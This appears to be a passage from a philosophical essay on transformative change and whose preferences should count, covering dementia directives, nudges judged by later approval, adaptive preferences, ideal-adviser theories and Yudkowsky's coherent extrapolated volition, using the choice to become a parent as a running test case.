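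In most versions of the experiment, people who thought the true self remained were also more likely to follow the later wish. The discount based on Parfit implies the opposite, since a strong connection to the earlier self would give the directive more force. Toomey (2022) suggests in *New Evidence on Dementia, Identity, and Decision-Making* that this may be because people presume that a patient who is still herself has simply changed her mind. So even people who agreed about how much of Mrs Black remained could disagree about what to do.

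### Working towards a value

Dementia is involuntary, but people sometimes change their values deliberately. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this aspiration. Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, gives the example of someone who tries to appreciate fine cooking before they can fully enjoy it. They act on what Callard calls an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good", and hope to understand that good better as they go. If they succeed, the later self completes a project that the earlier self began.

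Suppose a man finds opera dull but suspects he is missing something, so he keeps attending. If he loves the music two years later, his earlier self's attempt has succeeded. If he has only come to enjoy being seen there, it has failed, even though he is equally content. For the attempt to succeed, the later self must not only be content but also hold the value his earlier self was trying to acquire.

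It can be hard to tell whether someone who has changed has found what he was originally looking for. Suppose a man understood opera poorly when he started listening to it. His later self is best placed to judge whether he found what he wanted, but may misremember what that was. A record of what first attracted him would help. If he once wrote that he envied a friend who wept at a performance, this would be some evidence that he wanted the music and not the company.

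Callard's account also separates two women who would both rate parenthood at 9 after having a child. One wanted to become someone who would put a child first, and the other became pregnant by accident. Only the first woman's rating fulfils a wish she had before the change. Persad uses Callard's work to argue that a woman can value being transformed by motherhood without wanting dementia to transform her. Mrs Black never aspired to her present outlook, so she can't defend it as the completion of an earlier project, though it may deserve respect for other reasons.

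### What an AI would extrapolate

If doctors asked an AI what Mrs Black would want, these views would have it look for different things:

| View | What the AI would try to find out |
|---|---|
| Dworkin | Whether she made a competent decision about her present condition, and what it was |
| Dresser | How treatment, or going without it, would affect her as she is now |
| Walsh | What she prefers now |
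| Franklin-Hall | Which old values she never revised, and what she would have wanted just before her dementia if she had seen her present life |
| Paul | What each self prefers, with no further fact about which preference is really hers |
| A discount based on Parfit | What each self prefers, and how closely they are connected |
| Callard | Whether she had been trying to acquire her present values |

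Only some of these questions require extrapolation. Her carers could answer Walsh's question by watching and listening to her, and Dworkin's by reading her directive. Franklin-Hall's question requires predicting a reaction she never had, and that prediction would be as hard to check as the output of a patient preference predictor.

Schemes such as CEV concern changes that haven't happened yet, which weakens the case for the later self. Dresser wants doctors to protect a patient who can enjoy her day or be in pain. If a childless woman never has a child, the mother she would have become will never exist, so there is nobody to protect. Franklin-Hall's theory doesn't give that imagined mother authority either, because the woman hasn't yet revised any of her values. But he suggests that people who expect their judgement to improve should adopt their future judgement now, and that those who expect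 it to get worse should disregard it. An AI that followed this advice would have to predict both what the woman's future judgement would be and whether it would be better than her present one.

On Callard's view, the imagined mother has a stronger claim if the woman is already trying to become like her. On Dworkin's view, the woman could give the forecast authority by asking the AI to act on what she would want as a mother. But her request would have to cover the specific change. She may have thought carefully about parenthood without considering whether an AI should follow the values she would hold after several more centuries of moral argument.

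## If the changed person approves, does that settle the matter?

If Lee's doctors ignored her directive and gave her the antibiotic, she would probably be glad the next morning. The woman deciding whether to have a child would probably be glad of her choice too if she became a mother. People often treat this kind of approval as proof that a decision was right. Economists and lawyers have examined the idea most closely in the case of nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents options. For example, a cafeteria that lists its salads first nudges its customers, who can still order anything.

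### Better off, as judged by themselves

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's 2008 book *Nudge* proposes that nudges should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) sorts the cases into three classes. In the first, people already know what they want and the nudge helps them get it. For example, a man with heart disease wants to take his pills but forgets, so his doctor texts him reminders. In the second, people struggle with self-control. For example, a student wants to drink less and succeeds after her university tells her how little most students drink. These people welcome the nudge both beforehand and afterwards, so it doesn't matter when we ask them.

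People in the third class would be content whichever way someone steered them. One woman stays in her default health plan and prefers it, whether it is cheap with limited cover or expensive with broad cover. Thomas, who is seriously ill, agrees to an operation if his doctor stresses what he could lose without it, but declines if his doctor stresses what he could lose by having it. Sunstein accepts that the test can't determine which of the two nudges is better in these cases, though it still rules out any nudge that people would dislike afterwards. To choose among the rest, he suggests investigating people's welfare directly, or finding out what well-informed people select when they have to make an active choice.

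Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test also gives no unique answer for transformative experiences, because people might be happy with their choices either way. They think a standard of welfare may supply the answer, despite serious doubts about whether anyone can compare such different lives on one scale.

The woman deciding whether to have a child fits this description. She would later prefer whichever life she had led, so an AI assistant would pass the test whether it steered her towards parenthood or away from it. Giving her unlimited time to think and removing her biases wouldn't help, because neither later preference has to rest on a mistake.

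An obvious repair is to ask her both before and after. Steering her towards parenthood would then fail, since she currently prefers the childless life by 6 to 4. But Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes someone for whom this version also goes wrong:

| When the person gives the rating | Childless life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting a child | 8 | 12 |
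| After deciding not to adopt | 120 | 128 |

This person prefers parenthood at every point, so a nudge to adopt would pass the test both times. But adopting would leave them with a life they rate at 12, while not adopting would have left them with one they rated at 120, with slight regret. If the ratings use the same scale throughout, adopting is a bad idea. The test misses this because it considers only which life the person prefers, and adopting lowers their ratings of both lives. Pettigrew's own solution is to combine the different selves' ratings into a weighted total.

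### Sugden's objection

Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, objects that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of their test. The first covers people who admit to a self-control problem. It makes sense to say that these people want the nudge, but Sugden thinks they are fairly rare. The second appeals to "latent preferences", meaning what people would choose if they were well informed and made no errors. It covers many more cases, but somebody else has to work out what those preferences are, so the test no longer protects people from paternalism.

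The planner also has to decide what counts as an error. In an example Pettigrew discusses, someone could raise their pension contributions from £140 to £200 a month, but they care much less about their retired self than about their present one. Some theorists consider this bias toward the present irrational and would correct it before asking whether the person approves of a nudge to save more. Others would leave it alone. The planner's verdict on the nudge can therefore depend on which theory they hold.

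Sunstein replies that he and Thaler never meant the test to rebut the charge of paternalism. They accept a mild paternalism, and the test limits what a paternalist may do. He also disputes that self-control problems are rare. In his online survey of about 200 people, 70 per cent said yes when asked whether they had any such problem, large or small. In a rejoinder, Sugden points out that the question was easy to say yes to and began by telling people that many others have the problem, which is itself a nudge. He prefers to look at how many people use tools to restrain themselves. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers were using a "panic button" to lock about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one in 900.

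Sugden's other point matters more for transformative choices. Thomas's judgement about the operation depends on how someone presents it, so his judgement can't determine how they should present it. Sugden also doubts that Thomas would stay satisfied. Shortly before surgery he might read a website that emphasises the risks, and wish he had refused.

A mother's judgement is probably steadier than this, since a website is unlikely to make her wish she had never had her daughter. But her judgement still depends on which life she has led, so she can't use it to choose between lives. Sunstein recognises that planners could pass his test by changing what people want, and cites the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother. He still considers later approval highly relevant to how well people think their lives are going.

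### Approval is easy to produce

Carlsmith raises the same problem for theories on which a person's real values are the ones they would have after an ideal process of reflection. One suggestion is that a process counts as ideal if the person would endorse it after going through it. But a process that made someone care only about paperclips could also convince them that their new values were right, and they would be glad of the process because it led them to make more paperclips. Carlsmith concludes that this test is too easy to pass, because a very wide variety of processes could pass it.

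Pettigrew suggests asking people whether they are glad of the nudge itself, not just the choice it led to. This would protect someone who loves her child but resents the people who manipulated her into having one, though not someone whose resentment the manipulation had also removed.

In another of Carlsmith's examples, an altruist learns that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to them. The novel contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. The altruist regards it as something like brainwashing, but after reading it would see it as a window onto a more compelling way of life. They can predict this perfectly and still not know whether to read it. An AI that tried to work out what the altruist would value after reading widely would face the same difficulty. It would report that the altruist's considered values are egoistic if its designers put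 the novel on the reading list, and it might report altruistic ones if they left it off, though the simulated reader would approve of the list in both cases.

Even unanimous approval can be weak evidence. *Transformative Experience* (Paul, 2014) describes a case in which you have one chance to become a vampire, and all your friends and relatives have already done it and say that it is amazing. They would say this if being a vampire were wonderful, but also if becoming one made people love the life regardless of what it was like.

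Approval is informative only if it is more likely in the first case than in the second. Suppose the altruist thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the novel teaches its readers something and a 50 per cent chance that it merely captures them, meaning that it changes their values without showing them anything they had missed. If 90 per cent of readers would approve in either case, hearing that a reader approves should leave the altruist at 50 per cent. But if only 30 per cent would approve of a book that had captured them, one reader's approval should raise the chance that it teaches something to 75 per cent:

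(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

This calculation assumes there is a fact about whether the novel teaches or captures. Carlsmith isn't sure there always is one when the change concerns only what a person values.

### The fox and the grapes

People can also come to approve of a life because they have no alternative. The philosopher Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, which is a preference that has changed to fit what is available. If all that matters is whether the fox gets what he wants, keeping the grapes from him does him no harm.

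Suppose a girl of 18 rates a life of study at 9 and a life at home at 3, but her country doesn't let women attend university. Ten years later she rates her life at home at 7 and finds the idea of studying dull. Adapting has been good for her, because the alternative was to spend those years in a life she rated at 3. But this doesn't make the ban good for the girl of 18, who could have had a life she rated at 9. Her contentment at 28 is evidence mainly about whether adapting helped her once she was shut out, rather than whether she should have been shut out. Similarly, many dialysis patients are happier than healthy people expect, which is good but isn't a reason to want kidney failure.

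Explaining away everyone's contentment like this would be a mistake. Elizabeth Barnes has criticised philosophers who treat a deaf person's preference for their own life over a hearing one as sour grapes. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, argues that such a preference can be entirely reasonable and still be a poor guide for someone who has yet to choose.

### Glad of a choice that was wrong

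Harman imagines a fourteen-year-old girl who is considering having a baby. The girl knows she would love the child and wouldn't wish she had waited. Harman accepts that this prediction is true and that the mother's gladness would be reasonable. But expecting to be glad is a bad reason to conceive now, because the girl's life will go much better if she waits, and she can see that.

To get from "I'll be glad I did it" to "I should do it", the girl needs a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. According to this principle, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you won't be in a worse position to judge by then, you should have that preference now. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible. In forming beliefs you aim at the truth, which stays the same, so you can treat a future self who is at least as well placed to judge as an expert. But what it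 is reasonable to prefer can change, because it depends partly on whom you love. The mother's love for her son gives her a reason to prefer the world in which he exists. The girl doesn't love him yet, so she lacks that reason. The mother can admit that her life would have been better if she had waited, and still not wish that she had.

Harman applies the same reasoning to parents deciding whether to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant. If they decline, they will come to love the deaf adult their child becomes, and won't wish for someone different. Harman thinks they should choose the implant anyway, because she believes deafness limits a person's life in important ways. Many deaf advocates disagree. But her objection to the principle depends only on the weaker claim that the parents' future love doesn't oblige them to decline.

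The girl would be glad either way, since she would also love a child she had in her twenties. Harman doesn't think this fully explains why her reasoning fails. When people expect to be glad either way, they often conclude that both options are reasonable, but for the girl, only waiting is reasonable.

Choosing the option that would make a person *more* glad doesn't work either. Harman describes a woman with four children who is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off, but the woman would love the child and find it unbearable to imagine them not existing. If she didn't have the child, she would feel only mildly satisfied that she had been sensible. In the table of parenthood ratings, a mother prefers her life by seven points and a childless woman prefers hers by five, but the larger gap may show only that love produces stronger preferences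 than contentment does.

Harman accepts some reasoning of this kind. When she was deciding whether to work on a paper or see a film, she realised that she would be glad to have worked, and she thinks this was a good reason to believe that she should. She would be glad because working was the better choice. She thinks later gladness is usually evidence that a choice is right, although it doesn't make the choice right. It stops being good evidence when the gladness would be unreasonable, or when it would come from misleading information, love for a particular person, or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

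Many parents' gladness comes at least partly from love for a particular child. This doesn't mean the woman in the example should stay childless. Unlike the fourteen-year-old, she has no overwhelming reason against having a child. She only prefers, at present, not to have one, by two points. Harman's argument removes one reason for overriding that preference and leaves any others in place.

### What the later self may have learned

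The best reason to take a mother's approval seriously is that she has experienced parenthood. If Paul is right, her earlier self did not know what it was like, and may have rated it at 4 because she imagined it wrongly.

The fact that the change produced the mother's approval isn't enough reason to ignore it. Consider a man who grew up despising immigrants, then worked alongside some and came to like them. He approves of how he has changed, and he wouldn't approve if it hadn't happened. If that disqualified his opinion, nobody could ever learn from experience that their values had been mistaken. His earlier contempt was also a product of his circumstances, and if he had stayed at home he would probably have remained satisfied with it. Similarly, the woman who stays childless and rates her life at 8 gives a rating shaped by her circumstances. We therefore can't reject a change just because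 it is self-ratifying, but we do need to know why the person approves.

Harman's exceptions also allow that a changed person may have learned something. A mother's love for her daughter may fully explain why she wouldn't undo the past, but it doesn't explain why she says she worries less about her career than she used to, or that she was wrong to think she would lose her friends. Those are claims about her life that other people can look into.

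### Telling learning from capture

Researchers, or an AI with good records, could begin by asking people for their reasons as well as their ratings. A woman who had a baby at fourteen may be glad of her son and still tell her niece to wait, and asking only whether she is glad would miss that advice. Advice alone isn't enough, because the vampires also recommend their life. It is more convincing if the person giving it can explain the benefits in terms of things she cared about before the change. If a childless woman mainly fears losing her independence, she can learn something useful from a mother who had the same fear and found that she kept most of hers.

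They could also test whether the later self still understands what she gave up. The novel's readers could write defences of altruism, and altruists who hadn't read it could try to distinguish these from essays by fellow altruists. If the readers can no longer explain why anyone would help a stranger, the novel has probably made them forget a reason rather than answered it. If the altruists can't tell the essays apart, such forgetting is less likely. The test is harder for the earlier self when the change involves an experience like parenthood, since she can't be expected to describe what she hasn't felt.

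Another kind of evidence is whether the same techniques would have worked with a different message. If the novelist could have used them to turn readers into saints or sadists, we learn little about egoism from the fact that the readers became egoists. Carlsmith considers whether this flexibility is a sign of illegitimate persuasion and finds two problems. People would have become attached to a different town or family if they had grown up in one, and we don't normally call that brainwashing. And some ideas might take hold of people because of their content, so that no other message would have worked.

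Changing the circumstances can help identify adaptive preferences. If the universities admit women and the 28-year-old immediately wants to enrol, her dislike of studying was probably an adaptation to the ban. If someone loves an experience machine, a device that produces bliss, their friends could see whether they still love it after a year away. But a preference can last without being the result of learning. A brain injury can change someone's values permanently, and a woman who missed her chance to study at 18 may have good reasons not to start at 28.

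It would also help to know how often the change goes wrong. If some parents regret having children, and their regrets match problems that outsiders can see, then the approval of other parents carries more weight, because the regret shows that becoming a parent doesn't make everyone approve. For the same reason, researchers should follow readers who abandoned the novel halfway or later returned to altruism, since a survey of its current admirers would leave them out.

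These tests could give different results for the two mothers who rate parenthood at 9. The mother who discovered a new kind of love might still describe her old life fairly and miss parts of it, while the one who simply stopped caring about her friends and work might struggle to say why they had ever mattered.

The evidence may not resolve a disagreement about values. Suppose a reader of the novel understands altruism perfectly, remains an egoist after years of hearing objections, and cannot point to anything the altruist has got wrong about the world. The altruist could accept all this and still decide not to read the book. Whether an AI should respect that decision depends on which ways of changing a person's values are legitimate.

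## Can an idealised version of the person give the answer?

A mother and a childless woman each know one of the two lives, and each tends to approve of the one she knows. A version of the woman who fully understands both might be a better judge. Philosophers call this imagined version an ideal adviser, and her role is to say what the actual woman should want. Several theories define a person's good as whatever their ideal adviser would recommend. CEV, Yudkowsky's proposal for a superintelligent AI, also relies on improved versions of people, so some objections to ideal advisers may apply to it too.

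### Railton's adviser

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines giving an ordinary person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, along with unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination. Railton calls the result A+. What A+ wants for himself may not help A, because their needs differ. For example, A+ doesn't want more information, since he already has it all, but A may badly need some. So Railton asks what A+ would want himself to want if he were in A's position.

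In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. His adviser, Lonnie-Plus, knows this, and also knows how much Lonnie would dislike drinking clear fluids and how quickly they would help. Given all this, Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want the clear fluids, so Railton concludes that they are good for Lonnie.

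The fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and situation, not because the adviser recommends them. The adviser is responding to those facts. Railton compares this to a fully informed person who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that some uranium will decay at a certain rate. The person thinks so because the laws of physics make that the chance.

Lonnie resembles Fred with his two boxes, because he wants to feel better throughout and is only mistaken about how to. Railton says less about people whose aims change. He defines what is good for someone at a particular time, and notes that the way interests evolve raises issues he can't go into. He also suggests that a large change in someone's beliefs can be broken down into small ones. If we know how each small change would affect A's desires, we may be able to extrapolate to A+. But this works only if the order of the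 changes doesn't affect the result, which Railton admits is "a big 'if'". If the order does affect it, the same A could become any of several different advisers.

Railton allows for ties. If A+ finds several sets of wants equally appealing, each is equally good for A. The woman's adviser might report that parenthood and childlessness would be equally good for her. But someone would still have to compare the two lives to reach that verdict.

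### Sobel's four objections

In a 1994 article, the philosopher David Sobel gave four reasons to doubt that an ideal adviser could make such comparisons.

His first objection is that there would be too many advisers. People's outlooks change over time, so fully informing a woman at 25 might produce a different adviser from fully informing her at 45. Picking one age seems arbitrary, and combining the advisers' recommendations requires a rule for weighing them against each other. Full information might bring the advisers into agreement, but this needs an argument, and Harman's point about love suggests that a fully informed mother would still disagree with her younger self.

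Living one life can also spoil a person's judgement of another. This is a problem if, as Sobel thinks, people have to experience some lives to evaluate them. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) recalls an example from the earlier article, in which an adviser tries to find out what each of a person's possible first kisses would be like. After a few, the adviser can no longer experience a kiss as someone who has never kissed anyone would. Similarly, an adviser who had already spent twenty years as a mother couldn't live the childless life as the childless woman would, because she would miss her children.

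One proposed solution is to erase the adviser's memories between lives. She would live as a mother, forget it, live without children, and then get both sets of memories back. Sobel objects that suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it, especially if the person remembering it cares about different things. Suppose the adviser remembers giving up a promotion to look after her daughter. A mother might remember this as an easy choice and a childless woman as a terrible loss. The adviser has both women's memories, but the procedure doesn't determine whose priorities she has. She may favour childlessness if its designer restores the woman's present priorities, or parenthood if the designer gives her a mother's priorities.

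Sobel also worries that the process might drive the adviser insane. Designers could require that the adviser stay sane, but perhaps anyone who did would be too unlike the original person to speak for her.

His last objection is that a near-perfect adviser might think ordinary lives not worth living. We might be horrified at the thought of living with severe mental damage after an accident. An adviser with vast knowledge and abilities might feel the same about our lives now, and recommend death. This judgement would reflect how much the adviser would lose by living as we do, rather than how good our lives are.

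The writer Gwern outlines Sobel's argument and several replies in *Against utilitarianism*. Gwern thinks the argument requires an adviser who never makes mistakes, and that most of the objections become much weaker if we drop this requirement. An adviser could then judge a life without having lived it, or occasionally contradict herself. A commenter points out that people already judge lives they haven't lived. If Alice spends a day reading a good book and Bob spends it being beaten up by angry baboons, we know whose day was better. Gwern answers that one easy comparison doesn't show that every comparison is possible, just as recognising that one computer program will halt doesn't show that we can tell for every program.

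Gwern is right about both points. An adviser who sometimes erred could still warn the woman against a life that almost anyone would find miserable. But allowing for errors doesn't help much with the choice to become a parent. We can't call the adviser's verdict a small error without some idea of the correct one, and the mother and the childless woman disagree about that.

In the 2009 article, Sobel still calls informed desires the most plausible basis for a theory of well-being, despite the problems he had raised. He thinks people should have an accurate idea of what an option would be like, because otherwise they want the option as they falsely imagine it. Someone who dreams of marrying a high-school sweetheart may really want a happy marriage that this person could never give them. This is a good reason to inform the woman about both lives, but we still don't know which of her outlooks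 to use in evaluating them once she is informed.

### Why should she listen to her adviser?

Even an adviser who could compare the two lives might have no authority over the actual woman. Connie Rosati made this objection in a 1995 article, and Norlin (1995) explains it in a review. To understand someone's options fully, the adviser may need emotional capacities the person lacks. For example, a tactless man's adviser has to empathise with the friends he hurts, and may therefore want him to be kinder. But the man doesn't share this empathy, so the advice may not move him. Norlin compares him to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary chocolate-loving version of himself would order chocolate pie.

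The woman deciding whether to have a child could react the same way. Suppose her adviser has felt a mother's love and recommends parenthood because of it. The woman may believe everything the adviser tells her about motherhood and still think the adviser is, in Rosati's words, "not really her".

Rosati isn't sure that this objection succeeds. According to Shemmer's *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011), Rosati allows that an adviser can have authority without being the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as the adviser addresses the concerns that made the person seek advice. An adviser who has lived as a mother can help if the woman wants to know whether she would lose her friends. But the adviser can't so easily speak for her on whether to become someone who puts a child before her friends, because the adviser has already become that person.

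Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's motives include ideals about what kind of person to be. This helps if the woman already wants to become more devoted to other people, since the adviser can appeal to an ideal she holds today. But it doesn't help if she has no such ideal, or if she also admires independence and hasn't decided between devotion and independence.

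Rosati's other objection resembles Sobel's worry about memory. Someone choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream keeps the same tastes either way, but someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity is choosing which feelings to develop. Fully appreciating each life requires being a different sort of person. Rosati thinks that an adviser who could appreciate both would be too changeable to have a settled character from which to prefer either. Norlin replies that this is a serious difficulty but doesn't prove that no such adviser could exist.

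Norlin also notes that both objections target *full* information. If the adviser knew only what the person herself could come to know, Rosati might accept the theory. In the parenthood case, this adviser would be the woman as she is now, after reading the best research and talking to many parents. She would easily recognise this adviser as herself. But if Paul is right, the adviser still wouldn't know what it is like to be a mother, and that knowledge was the main reason for consulting an adviser.

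Shemmer raises a problem about how advisers turn their own wants into advice. An adviser who has tasted many fine wines may want an expensive bottle for herself, yet know that it would be wasted on someone with an untrained palate. She could recommend only what would benefit the actual person, but this is circular if the theory defines benefit by her advice. Requiring her to be benevolent is also circular, because being benevolent means trying to promote someone's well-being.

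As a partial solution, Shemmer suggests that advisers should give only advice that the actual person could in principle reasonably accept. At a minimum, someone the person has good reason to trust must be able to see why the advice makes sense. Suppose an adviser learns all the facts, which permit but don't require converting to a religion, and converts. The adviser might now want the actual person to convert too, but it would be unreasonable for the person to do so for that reason alone. Parenthood seems similar, since full information permits the woman to prefer either life. Shemmer doesn't think this limit rescues the theory, because what an adviser limited in this way would recommend no longer matches our ordinary idea of what is good for someone.

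Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, presses a related point. David is miserable in a foreign country and about to turn on the radio, unaware that there is a music festival near his apartment. Zhuang asks how we could tell whether David's adviser would want him to go, and finds fault with each possible answer:

- If we can tell only by already knowing that music is good for David, the theory is circular.
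- If we rely on David's present love of music, his good depends on what he already desires. The theory also leaves out people who have never heard music but would love it.
- If we rely on a love of music that David would develop once he was fully informed, it isn't clear why this gives him a reason to go now, when he may feel nothing for music.

The charge of circularity seems weak, because facts about David may determine what his adviser would recommend even if we can't tell what that is. Railton could also answer the last charge. He counts Lonnie's ability to acquire new tastes among the facts that determine what is good for Lonnie, so he could say that David's capacity to love music is a fact about David now. But this answer doesn't help the woman. She has the capacity to love either motherhood or a childless life, and these capacities support opposite recommendations.

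### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky allows that CEV's extrapolation may not give one clear answer, so he proposes three measures of how far to trust it, which he calls improvised and expects to replace. He designed them to predict what humanity as a whole would want, and he thinks CEV should set a few background rules for the world instead of managing individual lives. So CEV wouldn't decide whether a particular woman has a child, but her case is a useful test of the measures.

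**Spread** is how hard it is to predict what someone would want. Yudkowsky's example is a person with a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. The uncertainty might come from quantum events, unknown facts or calculations too hard to carry out.

In the parenthood case, spread depends partly on how well the AI can predict what the woman will do. If she is as likely to have a child as not, the spread is large, because she will prefer whichever life she leads. If the AI is instead 95 per cent sure that she will stay childless, it can be about as sure that she will prefer the childless life, so the spread is small. But it is small only because the AI is confident about which path she will take, and she would still prefer parenthood if she had a child.

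The AI's own actions could also change the forecast. If it arranged free childcare, the chance that she would stay childless might fall from 95 to 60 per cent. Yudkowsky recognises the same problem on a larger scale in CEV, which would have to predict a future that its own output would help to shape. He was still working out how to stop the calculation from becoming circular.

Predicting what a population would want can be easier than predicting what one person would want. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree with some proposal, but doesn't know which people. Predicting for a population wouldn't help if a million women all had the ratings in the parenthood table, because each woman's possible later selves would still disagree.

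**Muddle** covers any inconsistency in someone's wishes, not only cases like the person who is unhappy both with a banana and without one. The woman's two later selves contradict each other, so this definition could cover her, though none of Yudkowsky's examples is of this kind. An AI that looked only for regret would find no muddle in her case.

**Distance** is how hard it would be to explain a wish to the person as they are now, and it also depends on how firm the steps of the extrapolation are. The person would readily agree with a short-distance wish once they heard the explanation. They would need long education and argument before a medium-distance wish seemed obvious in retrospect. They would find a long-distance wish incomprehensible.

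Suppose the woman prefers childlessness mainly because she thinks nobody would help her with a baby. If she learned that her parents were eager to help, she might immediately want a child, so that wish would be at a short distance. The wish she would have as a mother, after coming to value closeness far more than independence, is at least at a medium distance, but it doesn't fit the scale neatly. She can understand the statement that she would put her child first, so the wish isn't incomprehensible. If Paul is right, though, education and argument could never fully explain it to her, because she would need the experience. The wishes she would have after several centuries of moral argument might be incomprehensible to her.

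Yudkowsky thinks that when one person helps another, they should extrapolate the other's wishes only a short distance. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, because people are bad at extrapolating and too keen to interfere with others for their own good. He thinks an AI calls for different precautions, and would let it extrapolate further. For example, suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people. The AI looks inside Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, which he hopes to outgrow. A Fred who hated less would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky would not count the murder as something Fred wants in the relevant sense, even though this is a medium-distance extrapolation.

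This gives Yudkowsky a partial answer to Rosati. Fred already wishes he were less hateful, so the improved Fred has some authority over him. Yudkowsky applies the same idea to wisdom. An AI has to start with what the actual person would count as wise if they knew more and thought faster, because it can't identify a wiser person without some idea of wisdom. That improved person could then revise the definition, and so on, while the AI kept track of the growing distance from the actual person.

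For the woman, the result depends on what kind of person she wishes to be. If she clearly wants to become more nurturing, the AI can start from that wish. If she is torn between that and becoming more independent, Yudkowsky expects the uncertainty to spread to many other decisions. Even if she endorses the first step, each later step is endorsed only by the person the previous steps produced. The sequence could therefore be self-ratifying, like the paperclip example in the previous section.

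### Letting distant selves object but not command

Yudkowsky's original design limits the power of these distant selves by requiring much less agreement and certainty for the AI to prevent something than to bring it about. As distance and spread increase, the case for bringing something about should weaken much faster than the case for preventing something. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but is probably a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

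The rule works well when saying no leaves plenty of options open. Suppose the woman, who currently prefers not to have children, is considering sterilisation. The mother she might become could object, and the AI could urge her to wait, which would leave her free to have a child or not.

The rule is less helpful when there are only two options. If the possible mother vetoes childlessness, she in effect commands parenthood. If the possible childless woman also vetoes parenthood, no option is left. Yudkowsky says that where the future is unpredictable, CEV should leave options open and wait for people to decide. But this default isn't neutral either, because a woman who waits long enough will be childless.

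Later in the same document, Yudkowsky says that CEV is only a starting design, whose main purpose is to work out what design people would want in its place. His rule requiring broad agreement before any large positive step might make it too hard to replace the starting design with a better one. A requirement to compromise would be especially hard to remove if removing it also required compromise. He therefore reclassifies his rules about agreement and influence as features of "a Nice Place to Live", which extrapolated humanity could choose to add. They might still appear in the starting design, but only if they didn't make it harder to improve.

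So the veto rule isn't a fixed safeguard of CEV. Our extrapolated selves would decide whether to adopt it, even though it was supposed to limit their power.

The document also considers giving present-day people a veto over the future. A "Last Judge" would look at the outcome that CEV predicted and approve or reject it, but could not change the details. Yudkowsky thinks this may be necessary, but he doubts that the past should have so much power. He imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. He thinks even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage. A Last Judge might prevent a catastrophe, but might also reject moral progress that only a later self could appreciate. Likewise, if the woman vetoes motherhood because she finds its values alien, she might protect herself from harm or reject something good that she could appreciate only as a mother.

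### When to stop and where to start

Yudkowsky gives another rule for when the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, whether through spread, muddle or both. A young AI should leave the problem unsolved rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. He introduces this rule alongside the veto rule but does not seem to demote it, since he later repeats that designers must never force an AI to give a confident answer. If humanity doesn't want anything coherent, the AI should report that.

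This is a sensible precaution, but it might not apply to the woman. If the AI is 95 per cent sure that she will stay childless and be content, it will find little spread and no regret, so it will have no reason to stop. It would notice the problem only if it also compared her with the mother she is unlikely to become.

The answer may also depend on which definition of what people want the designers start with. Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable definitions may lead to different stable end points. Each end point would be the best possible one by its own standards, so nobody there would see a reason to leave. He also thinks the definitions might all lead to much the same place. An AI could survey the end points to see if one was obviously best. If several remained, Yudkowsky wouldn't mind which the AI reached, provided life there was good.

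This attitude is reasonable if every end point really is good. But the designers' choice of definition, as well as facts about people, may determine which one the world reaches. Yudkowsky acknowledges this, writing that the decision "to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and that the programmers' choices will make huge differences.

He does try to limit those choices. If the programmers reject CEV's first result, he would allow them about three tries in total, and he thinks that searching through many more for one they liked would be gerrymandering. Choosing among three results gives the programmers about 1.6 bits of influence over the future, where one bit is enough to choose between two options:

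log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6

This is tiny compared with the number of possible futures for humanity. But whether to have a child is a choice between two options, so 1.6 bits is more than enough to settle it. A designer who could consult the woman as she is now, then as a mother and as a childless woman of fifty, would get both answers and could stop at the preferred one.

Yudkowsky would also let the AI itself try a few definitions until one gave a coherent result. In the woman's case, each of the three selves gives a coherent result, so the AI would accept the answer of whichever self it tried first.

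### A parliament of possible selves

In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson asked whether Sobel's objections also threaten CEV. They argued that CEV has a different purpose from ideal adviser theories. Those theories define what is good for someone, so they have to give a plausible answer in every case. CEV is a method for finding out what people value, so it only has to be accurate enough for an AI to make the world a good place to live.

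They also described a procedure, inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a moral parliament, that avoids most of the objections. An AI would simulate many versions of a person, starting from different times in their life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions would become delegates, who would vote on what to do and trade support. Voting would deal with the problem of too many advisers. No delegate would have to live more than one life, so the AI wouldn't need to erase anyone's memories.

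Muehlhauser and Williamson acknowledged several weaknesses. A near-perfect delegate might still think the actual person would be better off dead. No delegate would have enough experience to compare all the lives. If most of a person's possible lives would drive them mad, choosing delegates at random could lead to "a vote by the mad". And sufficiently detailed simulations might be people to whom the AI's designers had moral obligations.

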